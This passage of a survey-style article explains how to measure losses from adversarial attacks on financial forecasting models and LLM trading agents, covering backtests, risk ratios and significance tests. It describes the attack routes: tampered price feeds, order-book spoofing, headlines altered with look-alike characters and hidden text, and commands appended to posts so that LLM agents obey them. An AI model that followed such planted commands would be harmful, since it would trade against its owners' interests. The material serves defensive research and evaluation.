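# Measuring damage from adversarial attacks on financial forecasting and trading models

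## How an attack becomes a loss, and what counts as damage

An adversarial attack on a financial model is a deliberate change to the model's inputs or instructions that makes it err. The attacker may alter a price feed, the list of orders waiting on an exchange, a news headline, or a software agent's instructions. Banks, funds and private traders use such models to forecast prices, choose what to buy and sell, and, increasingly, place the orders. Older systems read only numbers, while newer ones add a language model that reads the news. The newest are language-model agents, programs in which the model chooses its own steps and calls other software. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that read market data, write investment arguments, decide how much to buy and place the orders, some of them with real money.

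It is fairly easy to check whether an attack changed a model's output, but harder to work out how much money the change cost, because several steps lie between the output and the profit, and an error can shrink, vanish or grow at each one.

### From data to profit

Most algorithmic trading systems share a layout that *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) divides into three parts: code that cleans and condenses market data, a prediction model (which traders call the alpha model), and execution logic that turns the prediction into an order. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a system of this kind, simple enough to follow from start to finish, for ten large US stocks.

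At the end of each day, a neural network forecasts a stock's next-day price from its last 50 days of prices and trading volumes. The system subtracts today's price from the forecast and divides the result by today's price to get the expected price change. A language model matches each headline to a company and scores the headline's tone from −1 to +1. The system averages each stock's scores for the day, then averages those daily figures over seven days. The trading signal is a weighted sum of the expected price change and the seven-day average tone.

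The system buys when the signal is above a cut-off and sells short when it is below the negative of that cut-off. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. When the signal is between these two levels, the system holds cash. It commits a fixed fraction of the capital to each active signal, and its orders execute at the next morning's opening price. It earns the price move on each position, minus transaction costs and slippage, which is the gap between the price a trader expects and the price the trader gets.

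These details determine how far an error spreads. Suppose a false headline changes one day's tone from +0.7 to −0.7. The seven-day average shifts by only 0.2, but it stays shifted for seven days. If the signal was close enough to the cut-off for this shift to push it across, the system makes a wrong trade, which ties up or frees cash and so changes later purchases too. Otherwise, the trades stay the same. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, emphasise how automation amplifies errors when one step's output becomes a later step's input with little human checking. Averaging and the cut-off have the opposite effect and keep many errors from changing any trades.

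### Where an attacker can enter

An attacker can most directly target a trading model by altering the prices it receives. Nehemya and colleagues consider three cases: an intruder intercepts the data on its way from a broker to one trading program, a dishonest broker alters it, or an attacker takes over an honest broker's systems. The altered data reaches one trader in the first case and every trader who uses the broker's feed in the other two.

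An attacker can manipulate the order book, an exchange's public list of unfilled buy and sell orders, without breaking into any system. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) points out that anyone's orders appear in the data that everyone's models read. The paper's test models used an average of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares on offer or in demand, so an attacker could shift the input just by placing orders. Human traders have long done something similar by hand, placing orders they mean to cancel in order to fake supply or demand. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned this practice, known as spoofing, in the United States.

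An attacker who targets news can write the story, tamper with it between publisher and reader, or (much less plausibly) corrupt it at a commercial data vendor. Rizvani and colleagues use changes that a human reader would not see. They replace letters in a company's name with look-alikes from another alphabet, which stops the language model from matching the headline to the stock, and they add hidden text that reverses the headline's tone. Inventing news is easier still. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) deals with fabricated news that requires no access to the model, no capital and no expertise, only a public post. A small edit to someone else's post may also be enough. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes quoting an influential Twitter user and altering a word or two.

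An attacker can also target an agent's instructions. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, distinguish an outsider who plants content on news sites and social media from an attacker who rewrites the prompt of an agent inside the system. The outsider can also append commands to an ordinary post in the hope that the language model will obey them. *TradeTrap* (2025) covers more of the agent, dividing it into market intelligence, strategy, the portfolio ledger and trade execution, each of them open to attack. A false ledger entry complicates measurement because the agent can make a sound forecast and still place the wrong order, based on the wrong holdings.

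Some attackers act earlier, corrupting the model's training data. Measuring the damage then requires a second copy of the model trained on clean data, because removing the manipulation from today's inputs would change nothing.

### What the attacker knows, and how much may change

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the target model completely, including its parameters, and can calculate which small change to the input moves the output most. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge. In the black-box tests of Nehemya and colleagues, the attacker prepares the change on a substitute model and applies it to the unknown one, relying on the fact that different models tend to share weaknesses.

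White-box attacks are useful for finding a model's weak points, but they are hard for a real adversary to carry out because trading firms guard their models. Goldblum and colleagues describe another difficulty, specific to markets: an attacker who optimises orders against a full minute of data needs data from the end of that minute to choose the orders at its start. Both research groups therefore also compute a single pattern in advance from past data and add it to later market data.

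An attacker's knowledge of a model is separate from their control over its inputs. Na and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can rewrite an agent's prompt but knows nothing about the underlying language model's parameters. A damage figure is hard to interpret unless the attacker's knowledge and control are both stated.

It also needs a perturbation budget, the limit on how much of the input the attacker may change and by how much. For prices, Nehemya and colleagues set the size at 0.02% of the share price, or three cents on a $150 share. They use a percentage because a change of one dollar is trivial for a $2,000 share and enormous for a penny stock. For orders, Goldblum and colleagues consider three yardsticks:

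- **Capital required:** the money the attacker would need if every order went through.
- **Cost:** the change in the value of the attacker's own cash and shares over the course of the attack.
- **Relative size:** the attacker's shares as a percentage of all the shares on the book.

The first two can differ greatly, because an order that never executes ties up capital but costs almost nothing. In their budgets for text, Rizvani and colleagues allow changes to the headlines about one stock on one day, while Na and colleagues by default corrupt one news item or post in ten. There is no common unit for comparing a three-cent change to every price with one changed headline a year, so a larger loss under one budget does not show that a system is weaker than one tested under another.

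### Damage as a difference

From here on, damage means the value of a measure in the attacked run minus its value in a baseline. The baseline is usually the clean run, in which the same system runs on the same market data without the manipulation, though researchers sometimes choose another. The sign of a harmful change depends on whether higher or lower values of the measure are better. If a system returns 12% in the clean run and 9% under attack, the damage to its return is −3 percentage points. If its average forecast error rises from 1.0 to 1.4 points, the damage is +0.4 points.

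The system with the 9% return is still making money, so its owners have no obvious reason to suspect anything, as Rizvani and colleagues observe. Conversely, an attacked system that loses 5% in a falling market has suffered no damage by this measure if it would have lost 5% without the attack.

In an experiment, the researcher can run the system with and without the attack, but the victim of a live attack sees only the attacked run. The clean result is then a counterfactual. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021), in *Black-box model risk in finance*, note that financial history in general supplies only one path and does not show what would have happened in other circumstances.

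In an invented case from Ren and colleagues, an altered headline reports an upgrade for the chipmaker Nvidia. A trading agent stores a note that the company's outlook is positive, buys 2,000 shares two days later and 1,000 more two days after that. On the ninth day a loss triggers a review. Suppose each share has lost $5 by then, so the account is down $15,000. If the agent would have bought 1,000 of those shares without the headline, $5,000 of the loss would have happened anyway, and the damage from the attack is $10,000. The brokerage statement shows only the total loss, not how much of it the headline caused.

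Reviewers can try to recover the missing figure by rerunning the agent's decisions with and without the headline. This requires the original inputs, the exact model and prompt, and the contents of the agent's memory. For the runs without the headline, reviewers also need to remove the note the agent wrote in response to it. Agents do not reliably repeat a decision on identical inputs, so one rerun may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the attack. Running each version several times gives a better estimate but costs more.

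### Four levels of damage

Damage can be measured at four levels: the forecast, the decision, the portfolio, and the effect on other market participants. Even in a very simple system, damage at one level does not always mean damage at another.

For example, a model might buy $100,000 of a stock whenever it forecasts a rise above 0.5%, and otherwise do nothing. An attacker lowers the forecast on two occasions, and the stock then rises 2% each time. The results below ignore trading costs.

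| | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clean forecast | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Attacked forecast | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Damage to forecast error | +0.2 points | +0.9 points |
| Clean decision | Buy | Buy |
| Attacked decision | Do nothing | Buy |
| Damage to profit | −$2,000 | $0 |

The first attack pushes the forecast below the cut-off, which cancels the purchase and its $2,000 gain. The second moves the forecast more than four times as far but causes no loss, because the resulting forecast of 0.6% is still above the cut-off.

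The levels diverge further if the outcome changes. If the stock had risen by only 0.4% after the first attack, the manipulated forecast would have been exactly right and the clean one slightly wrong. The attack would have reduced forecast error, but the owner would have missed a $400 profit. If the stock had fallen by 2%, the attack would have saved the owner $2,000.

These results depend on the trading rule. If the system instead invested $100,000 for each percentage point of forecast rise, the second attack would cut the purchase from $150,000 to $60,000, and the system would forgo $1,800. A changed decision can be harmless too. In the trading rule that Na and colleagues use, a "buy" puts all the capital into the stock, and a further "buy" while the system already owns it does nothing. An attack that turns "hold" into "buy" when the system already owns the stock counts as a success at the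 decision level but leaves the portfolio unchanged.

The fourth level includes people who may have no connection to the system under attack. In the first example, the $2,000 the owner missed went to whoever would have sold the shares, because they still held them when the price rose. Other attacks spread losses more widely. Nehemya and colleagues raise the possibility that a corrupted broker feed could steer many trading programs at once, and that their orders would then distort supply and demand for traders who never received the false data. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) studies the effect on other participants directly, using a simulated order book.

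### Backtests and paired backtests

Most estimates of damage to a portfolio come from backtests, which replay past market data through a trading system and record what it would have earned. The researcher has to assume when orders go through, at what price and with what fees. Rizvani and colleagues charge a fee for each share traded and allow for slippage, while Na and colleagues trade at the daily closing price with no costs. Each simulated decision must also use only information available at the time. Deciding on one day's data and trading the next morning keeps later prices out of the decision, but a language model may have been trained on text about the test period, so Na and colleagues use only market data from after their models' training ended. Even a careful backtest covers only conditions that occurred, and Goldblum and colleagues warn that a model in live use can behave in extreme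 ways that no historical data had revealed.

A paired backtest runs the replay twice, once clean and once attacked, changing only the manipulated input. Rizvani and colleagues change the headlines for one stock on one day, then rerun the whole period with the same market data, costs and rules. They log what happened to the language model's output, whether the trading action changed, and how far the final return moved, and repeat the test for other days and stocks. Na and colleagues use a narrower version to measure the effect of a single decision. They keep the clean sequence of decisions, swap in one attacked decision, replay the trades and subtract the clean final capital from the new one. Because the later decisions stay fixed, this version isolates the effect of one error but misses any further errors the false headline would have caused, which a full rerun can capture.

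Pairing a clean run with an attacked run removes much of the uncertainty about a backtest's assumptions, since both runs share them, but not all of it. If an attack makes the system trade more often, leaving out fees overstates the attacked run's returns more than the clean run's. If a language model learned the real outcome in training, it may give a false headline too little weight, and the measured damage will be too small. Both runs also use the same recorded prices, which do not respond to the system's trades, so a paired backtest can measure damage to the forecast, the decision and the portfolio but not to other traders.

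## What return and risk measures can detect

A paired backtest produces two lists of daily returns, one from the clean run and one from the attacked run. Researchers usually reduce each list to a few standard measures and compare those. Every measure discards some information, so an attack can look harmless if its effect lies in the discarded part.

### The formulas

In the table, T is the number of trading days in the record, and 252 is roughly the number in a year. The risk-free rate is the daily return on cash.

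| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative return | (end value − starting value) ÷ starting value | Total gain or loss over the period |
| Annualised return | (end value ÷ starting value)^(252/T) − 1 | The yearly growth rate if the same pace continued |
| Volatility | Standard deviation of daily returns × √252 | How widely returns swing around their average |
| Sharpe ratio | (average daily return − risk-free rate) ÷ standard deviation of daily returns × √252 | Return above cash per unit of volatility |
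| Sortino ratio | (average daily return − risk-free rate) ÷ downside deviation × √252 | Return above cash per unit of downward movement |
| Maximum drawdown | Largest value of (highest value so far − current value) ÷ highest value so far | The worst fall from a peak |
| Calmar ratio | Annualised return ÷ maximum drawdown | Yearly return per unit of worst fall |
| Expected shortfall (5%) | Average loss on the worst 5% of days | How bad a very bad day is |

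Downside deviation measures how far daily returns fall below the risk-free rate. It is the square root of the average squared shortfall over all T days, with days that beat the rate counted as zero. Risk.net's glossary entry *Sharpe ratio* explains that ordinary volatility counts sudden gains as risk just as it does sudden losses, while the Sortino ratio counts only the losses. The Calmar ratio, which *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) credits to Young (1991), replaces volatility with the single worst fall.

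Papers do not always print the formula they used. *TradeTrap* omits the annualising factor of √252 from its formulas for volatility and the Sharpe ratio, but it reports a volatility of 13.7% for an agent whose worst fall in a month was 2.3%. Daily volatility of 13.7% would have caused much larger falls, so the figure must be annualised. The factor is almost 16, so Sharpe ratios from different papers can't be compared without checking whether each one includes it.

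### Three attacks with the same cost

An invented trading system gains 1.05% a day for 14 trading days, loses 0.95% a day for the next 14, and repeats this cycle nine times in a year. Without an attack, it returns 12% for the year, and each of three attacks removes roughly half of that return. The first takes 0.02 percentage points off every day's return, perhaps through slightly worse prices on the system's orders. The second turns a single 0.95% daily loss into a 5.8% loss and changes nothing else. The third keeps half the capital in cash, which earns nothing, all year.

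| | Clean run | Slow drain | One large loss | Half in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative return | 12.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| Volatility | 15.9% | 15.9% | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Sortino ratio | 1.18 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Maximum drawdown | 12.5% | 12.8% | 16.8% | 6.4% |
| Calmar ratio | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Expected shortfall (5%) | 0.95% | 0.97% | 1.32% | 0.48% |

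The cumulative return detects all three attacks but gives almost the same figure for each. It depends only on the portfolio's first and last values, so it would miss an attack that caused a 30% loss in spring if a lucky rebound recovered it by December. The annualised return has the same limitation, and over a one-year record it equals the cumulative return.

The slow drain leaves volatility unchanged, because subtracting the same amount from every return does not alter their spread. The large loss raises volatility a little. Holding half the money in cash halves it, which would look like an improvement if volatility were the only measure.

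The Sharpe ratio falls under the first two attacks, but it hardly distinguishes steady small losses from a sudden 5.8% loss, since one bad day in 252 raises the standard deviation by only about 6%. It does not change under the third attack, which halves the position. This halves both the average return and the volatility, so the ratio stays at 0.79 even though half the profit is lost.

Like the Sharpe ratio, the Sortino ratio does not detect an attack that shrinks gains and losses equally. It is more sensitive than the Sharpe ratio to an attack that cancels only trades that would have made money. Losing those gains reduces volatility, which limits the fall in the Sharpe ratio. Downside deviation does not change, so the Sortino ratio falls in proportion to the lost return.

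Maximum drawdown detects a single large loss well, but it is much less sensitive to the drain, which deepens each 14-day fall by only about 0.3 points. A loss also changes it only by adding to the largest fall or creating a larger one. If a system had already fallen 20% in March and recovered, an attack that caused a separate 8% fall in September would leave its maximum drawdown at 20%. The Calmar ratio is better at detecting the drain because its numerator is a return, but it doesn't change when half the money is held in cash.

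Expected shortfall averages the worst 13 days of this year, so the large loss raises it from 0.95% to 1.32%. Small losses spread over ordinary days hardly affect it. In a one-month record, the worst 5% of days is a single day, so expected shortfall is just that day's loss.

None of these measures uses the portfolio's holdings. Suppose a fourth attack moved all the money from twenty stocks into one that happened to follow the same path as the old portfolio. Every figure would match the clean run, although one company's bankruptcy could now wipe out the account. To catch this, *TradeTrap* also records the largest holding's share of the portfolio, as a daily average and a peak. In one test on market data from October 2025, an attack hid a holding from a trading agent, which kept buying more of the same stock. The agent's return rose from 7.8% to 9.8% and its Calmar ratio from 64 to 68, while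 its average largest holding rose from 26% to 44% of the portfolio.

### A better ratio with less money

A ratio can even improve when an attack reduces the owner's profit. Suppose a clean run earns 10% above the risk-free rate with a volatility of 20%, for a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. In the attacked run, false bad news keeps the system out of its most volatile stock, and it earns 6% above the risk-free rate with a volatility of 10%. The Sharpe ratio rises to 0.6, but the owner of a $1 million account earns $40,000 less.

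An attack can reduce a trading system's return and still raise its Sharpe ratio. This happens whenever volatility falls by a larger fraction than the return above cash. If volatility falls by 50% and the return above cash by 40%, for example, the Sharpe ratio rises by 20%. The Calmar ratio, which divides return by maximum drawdown, has the same weakness. If an attack reduces a system's return from 20% to 12% and its maximum drawdown from 10% to 5%, its Calmar ratio rises from 2.0 to 2.4.

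When a system earns less than cash, an attack can raise its Sharpe ratio while making its returns both lower and more volatile. For example, a system that trails cash by 5% with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of −0.5. If an attack makes it trail cash by 8% with a volatility of 20%, the ratio rises to −0.4.

The Sharpe ratio can be positive for an account that has lost most of its money, because it uses the simple average of daily returns and ignores compounding. A portfolio that gains 100% and then loses 60% has an average return of +20%, but $100 invested in it becomes $200 and then $80. In an extreme case from *TradeTrap*, an attacked agent lost 61% of its capital in a month and still had a Sharpe ratio of +1.98. The agent's published volatility and Sharpe ratio imply an average daily return of about +7%. An attack's effect on the Sharpe ratio is therefore hard to interpret without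 also knowing its effect on cumulative return.

### What annualising does to a short record

Annualising a return assumes that the rest of the year will go exactly like the period tested, which is a strong assumption when the test is short. A gain of 5% in one month becomes 1.05^12 − 1, or about 80% a year. Annualising also magnifies the damage from an attack. If an attack cuts the month's gain from 5% to 4%, the annualised return drops from about 80% to 60%, so a loss of one percentage point becomes a loss of about twenty. The cumulative return, reported with the test dates, is safer for any test much shorter than a year.

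To annualise a Sharpe ratio, analysts multiply it by the square root of the number of periods in a year, √252 for daily returns or √12 for monthly ones. This works if each period's return is unrelated to the last. If gains tend to follow gains and losses follow losses, annual returns vary more than the formula assumes, and the annualised ratio is too high. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that the √12 rule holds only in very special circumstances. In Lo's data, ignoring the correlation between monthly returns overstated one hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%, and correcting for it could change the ranking of funds dramatically.

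### How precisely a record fixes the Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio in a backtest is what the CFA Institute's *sharpe ratio and the information ratio* describes as the historical ratio, which uses returns that occurred in place of expected ones. As a guide to the system's long-run quality it is only an estimate, since a different year would have given a different figure. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. *Optimal Dynamic Strategies on Gaussian Returns* (2019) quotes Lo's formula for it:

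standard error = √((1 + ½SR²) ÷ n)

SR is the Sharpe ratio per period, before annualising, and n is the number of periods. The formula assumes a large sample of independent returns that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

An annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.0 is only 0.063 per day, so with daily returns the ½SR² term in the ratio's standard error is close to zero, and the standard error is about 1/√n, where n is the number of days. Multiplying by √252 to annualise gives 1/√T, where T is the length of the record in years. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, which is about ±2.0 with one year of data and ±0.6 with ten. Narrowing the margin to ±0.2 would take 96 years of data.

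For a single month, the margin is 1.96 × √12, or about ±6.8. A system with no skill could easily show an annualised Sharpe ratio of 5 or −5 over a month. The margin is itself rough because it comes from a large-sample formula. Coleman (2017), in *How Precision of the Sharpe Ratio Improves With Monthly Data*, found that such formulas generally work well with more than two years of monthly returns, and a month of daily returns contains only 21 observations.

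Measuring returns more often than monthly barely improves the precision of an estimated Sharpe ratio. If the true annual ratio is 1.0, Lo's formula gives a standard error of 1.22/√T for yearly returns, 1.02/√T for monthly returns and 1.00/√T for daily returns. Moving from yearly to monthly data improves the estimate of volatility, which is the gain Coleman studied. After that, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the average return, and only a longer record reduces it. O'Connor (2024), in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, reaches the same conclusion about comparisons between two ratios. Switching from monthly to daily returns multiplies the number of observations by about 21, but the gap between the two daily ratios shrinks in the same proportion as its standard error.

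### Testing the difference between two ratios

These wide margins apply to a single ratio. A clean run and an attacked run trade on the same days and hold mostly the same stocks, so a lucky month raises both ratios, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of the luck. The amount that cancels depends on ρ, the correlation between the two runs' returns, which is 0 when the returns are unrelated and 1 when they move exactly together.

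Jobson and Korkie (1981), in *Performance Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe and Treynor Measures*, introduced the test that became standard for such comparisons, and Christoph Memmel corrected it in 2003. O'Connor reproduces Memmel's standard error for the difference, which can be rearranged as:

standard error = √([2(1 − ρ) + ½(S₁² + S₂² − 2ρ²S₁S₂)] ÷ n)

S₁ and S₂ are the two per-period Sharpe ratios. The test statistic is the observed difference between them divided by this standard error. If it is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level, meaning that two systems with equal true Sharpe ratios would show a gap this large less than 5% of the time.

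With daily returns the second half of the formula is usually tiny, which leaves a convenient approximation for annualised ratios: √(2(1 − ρ)/T), with T in years. Suppose an attack lowers the Sharpe ratio from 1.0 to 0.7. The difference of 0.3 reaches the 5% level when

T = 2(1 − ρ) × (1.96 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 85 × (1 − ρ) years.

If the two records are independent, as they would be for unrelated systems in unrelated markets, this takes about 85 years. With a correlation of 0.9, it takes about 8.5 years. A correlation of 0.98 is plausible when an attack changes only a few trades, and pairing the runs then cuts the time by a factor of fifty, to about 1.7 years.

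The example does not account for statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. If the true difference is 0.3, a 1.7-year record has only about a 50% chance of showing a significant one, because the observed difference will fall below 0.3 about half the time. A power of 80%, a common minimum, requires roughly twice as much data, or about 3.5 years for the paired runs and 174 years for the independent ones.

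O'Connor argues that researchers routinely neglect statistical power. One of his examples compares a portfolio with an annualised Sharpe ratio of 0.52 to a benchmark with a ratio of 0.35, where the correlation between their returns is 0.80. A test would detect the difference only 32% of the time with 30 years of monthly data, and 78% of the time with 100 years. Finding no significant difference after a year or two of testing is therefore weak evidence that an attack is harmless.

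### Fat tails and runs of bad days

The Jobson–Korkie test, even in its corrected form, assumes that returns are normally distributed and independent from day to day. Real returns have fatter tails, meaning more extreme days, and turbulent days tend to cluster. An attack that causes one enormous loss makes the tails even fatter.

Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, simulated pairs of strategies with equal true Sharpe ratios, using 120 observations at a time, and counted how often each test wrongly found a difference at the 5% level. With well-behaved returns, the corrected Jobson–Korkie test was wrong 5.0% of the time, which is the intended rate. The error rate rose to 10.7% with fat tails, and to 14.5% with fat tails plus a mild dependence between successive returns.

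Their alternative is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the recorded data. The researcher cuts the record into blocks of consecutive periods and draws blocks at random, with repeats allowed, until the new record is as long as the old one. Each block keeps the two strategies' returns for the same period together, preserving their correlation, and keeps neighbouring periods together, preserving much of the dependence over time. The researcher then computes the difference in Sharpe ratios and its standard error for each new record, and uses the results to build a 95% interval around the original difference. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant. In the hardest simulation, with fat tails and dependence, this method was wrong 5.1% of the time.

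The choice of test can reverse a conclusion. Ledoit and Wolf compared the Sharpe ratios of two hedge funds over the ten years to December 2003. The older test gave a p-value of 1.0%, apparently strong evidence that the ratios differed, while the bootstrap gave 29.4%. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true ratios were equal.) O'Connor objects that this comparison should never have been made, because he calculated that the two funds' returns had a correlation of 0.00, which left the test with too little power to settle the question from ten years of data. His criticism is of how people use the bootstrap, and in his own simulations with simple returns he found no disagreement between his p-values and those from Ledoit and Wolf's code. The returns from a clean and an attacked run of the same system are usually much more correlated, so his objection has less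 force there.

### The replayed period and other periods

A significance test is used to draw conclusions about periods other than the one tested. The damage within a single replay has no sampling error if the system always makes the same decisions from the same inputs.

In the invented system, the single large loss leaves the attacked returns with a correlation of 0.96 with the clean ones and lowers the Sharpe ratio by 0.33. The standard error of that difference over one year is about 0.29, so the difference is far from statistically significant, even though the owner certainly lost the money. The slow drain lowers the ratio slightly less, but its returns are perfectly correlated with the clean ones, so the standard error is close to zero and a short record is enough to establish the difference.

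The bootstrap cannot precisely estimate the effect of a single bad day either. The confidence interval would be wide, because about 37% of the resampled records would leave that day out and others would include it two or three times. Extending the backtest by five years would add no information about the attack, which would still have happened only once. To estimate what such an attack usually costs, a researcher needs to repeat it on many dates and stocks, as Rizvani and colleagues did with their altered headlines, and treat each difference between a clean and an attacked run as one observation.

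## Tests on forecasting models: error before and after an attack

Many tests of attacks on forecasting models don't produce a record of trades, which return and risk measures require. Instead, the researcher compares the clean and attacked forecasts with what happened and reports the change in forecast error. This test is easy to repeat thousands of times and requires no assumptions about fees or order prices. How closely the change in error relates to financial loss depends on the error measure and on how good the forecasts were before the attack.

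### Measures of forecast error

In the table, y is the actual value, and "error" means the distance between y and the forecast, ignoring its sign.

| Measure | Formula | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Average error | Returns, or the price of one stock |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | √(average of the squared errors) | The same, when large misses matter most |
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | Average of (error ÷ size of y) | Prices |
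| Normalised MAE (NMAE) | Sum of errors ÷ sum of the sizes of y | Prices |
| Scaled error | MAE of the model ÷ MAE of a naive forecast | Prices, or returns with a suitable naive forecast |
| Directional accuracy | Share of forecasts with the right sign | Returns and price changes |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz | Forecasts that give a probability distribution |

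MAE and RMSE are in the same units as the data, so an average of dollar errors over many stocks mostly reflects those with high share prices. Returns are already on a common scale.

Percentage errors work for prices, which are rarely close to zero, but not for returns, which often are. If a share goes from $100 to $100.10 and the forecast was $101, the price forecast is off by 0.9%. The same forecast implies a return of 1% when the actual return was 0.1%, which is an error of 900%. *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (Deza, Travers and colleagues, 2021) forecasts daily returns for eight US stocks and reports percentage errors between 113% and 198% before any attack. A forecast of zero every day would have scored exactly 100%. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) reports an error of 3.5%, but it forecasts prices, so the lower figure doesn't show that its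 model is better.

A scaled error makes it easier to see whether a model beats a naive forecast, usually that tomorrow's price will equal today's. If a share typically moves 1% a day, the naive forecast has an error of only about 1%. A scaled error of 1 means the model does no better than that forecast. Directional accuracy also needs a baseline. Stocks rise more often than they fall, so Deza and colleagues compare their models with the better of "always up" and "always down" instead of with 50%.

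In the CRPS formula, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or lower, and 1[y ≤ z] jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome, y. The score adds up the squared gap between the two curves, so a forecast scores well if it puts most of its probability near the actual outcome. For a single-value forecast, CRPS equals the absolute error. CRPS can detect an attack that changes the model's confidence but barely moves its central forecast. When Deza and colleagues widened the forecast distribution for the car-parts maker BorgWarner, RMSE rose by 0.6% and CRPS by 2.1%.

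### Six foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a network trained on data from many fields so that it can forecast series that were not in its training data. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six such models: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. All six were public by early 2025, so they were fairly old by December 2026.

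Their perturbation budget has two parts. One is the share of the 128 input points that the attacker may change, by default the most recent ones, which turned out to be the most sensitive. The other, ε, is the largest change allowed to any point, as a multiple of the input's variance. Each part takes the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the main results are averages over all 16 combinations. If the data are first rescaled to a variance of 1, the largest budget allows a conspicuous change of a full standard deviation at every point.

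The researchers used three attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box method that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the error most, then trims the change to fit the budget. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) is a black-box method that estimates that direction by making small changes to the input and measuring how the output changes. SimBA, also black-box, tries random directions and keeps those that increase the error. The attacker doesn't know the future values, so each attack pushes the forecast away from the one the model makes on clean input.

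To compare models, Zhang and colleagues introduce the Relative Error Deviation, or RED:

RED = (attacked error − clean error) ÷ clean error

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A RED of 0 means the attack had no effect, and a RED of 1 means the error doubled. For attacks that steer the forecast towards a chosen target, the numerator changes sign, so a higher RED still means a more successful attack. The next table gives the range of RED over eight datasets, using NMAE as the error.

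| Model | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | Not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |

Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort values into bins, which leaves PGD no usable gradient. TimeMoE's low PGD scores may also be misleading. On all eight datasets, the black-box attack did more damage to it than PGD, even though PGD is a white-box attack and has more information about the model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's internal switching between sub-networks disrupts the gradient. If so, PGD missed a weakness that a better white-box attack might find.

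The eight datasets cover road traffic, cloud-computing logs, electricity use, power equipment, retail sales, weather, solar power and births, and none is a series of market prices. Many have strong daily or weekly cycles that a model can learn, which stock prices mostly lack, so the figures are weak evidence of how much an attack would damage a financial forecast.

### When a low clean error inflates the ratio

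Zhang and colleagues warn that RED can overstate the damage from an attack when the clean error is very low, and their published figures include examples. Multiplying the clean error by 1 + RED gives the approximate attacked error, since the clean errors are reported to only two decimals.

| Model and data | Attack | Clean NMAE | RED | Attacked NMAE | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, US births | SimBA | 0.02 | 3.16 | 0.08 | +0.06 |
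| TabPFN-TS, US births | SimBA | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.35 | +0.25 |
| TimesFM, US births | PGD | 0.02 | 30.28 | 0.63 | +0.61 |
| TimesFM, cloud logs | PGD | 0.91 | 14.59 | 14.2 | +13.3 |

On the births data, TimesFM's forecasts under the SimBA attack are about as good as TabPFN-TS's clean ones, so TimesFM would be the better choice for forecasting births with or without the attack. Its higher RED nevertheless makes it look more fragile than TabPFN-TS.

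The two PGD results are harder to rank. RED is twice as high for births, but the absolute damage is about 22 times as large for the cloud logs. However, the clean forecast of the cloud logs was already nearly useless, since forecasting zero throughout gives an NMAE of 1. The births forecast went from very good to very bad, so its owner arguably lost more. Readers need both the clean and attacked errors to see this, which is why Zhang and colleagues also plot the absolute error against the budget.

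Long-range forecasts mostly had a lower RED than short-range ones, and the larger version of TimesFM had a lower RED than the smaller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both differences come from weaker clean forecasts, which increase the denominator of RED, and not from greater robustness.

Damage also varies widely between datasets when the error is not a ratio. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) attacked the Spacetime model while trying to evade a detector. MAE rose from 0.012 to 0.069 on San Francisco traffic, but only from 379.1 to 380.3 on US births. Another attack, tested against a different detector, raised the births error to 922.4. A small increase may therefore mean only that one attack performed poorly under one constraint.

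*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) raises a more basic objection to attacks that alter each input window separately. A model that forecasts every day from the last 128 days uses each day's value in up to 128 overlapping windows. Such an attack may give that day a different false value in each window, which no single corrupted data feed could supply. *INTARG* (2026) avoids another unrealistic assumption, that the attacker can alter the entire input. Its attack on streaming data changes only a few points, when the model is confident, but the tests used power data, not financial data.

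### Changing the trend of a stock forecast

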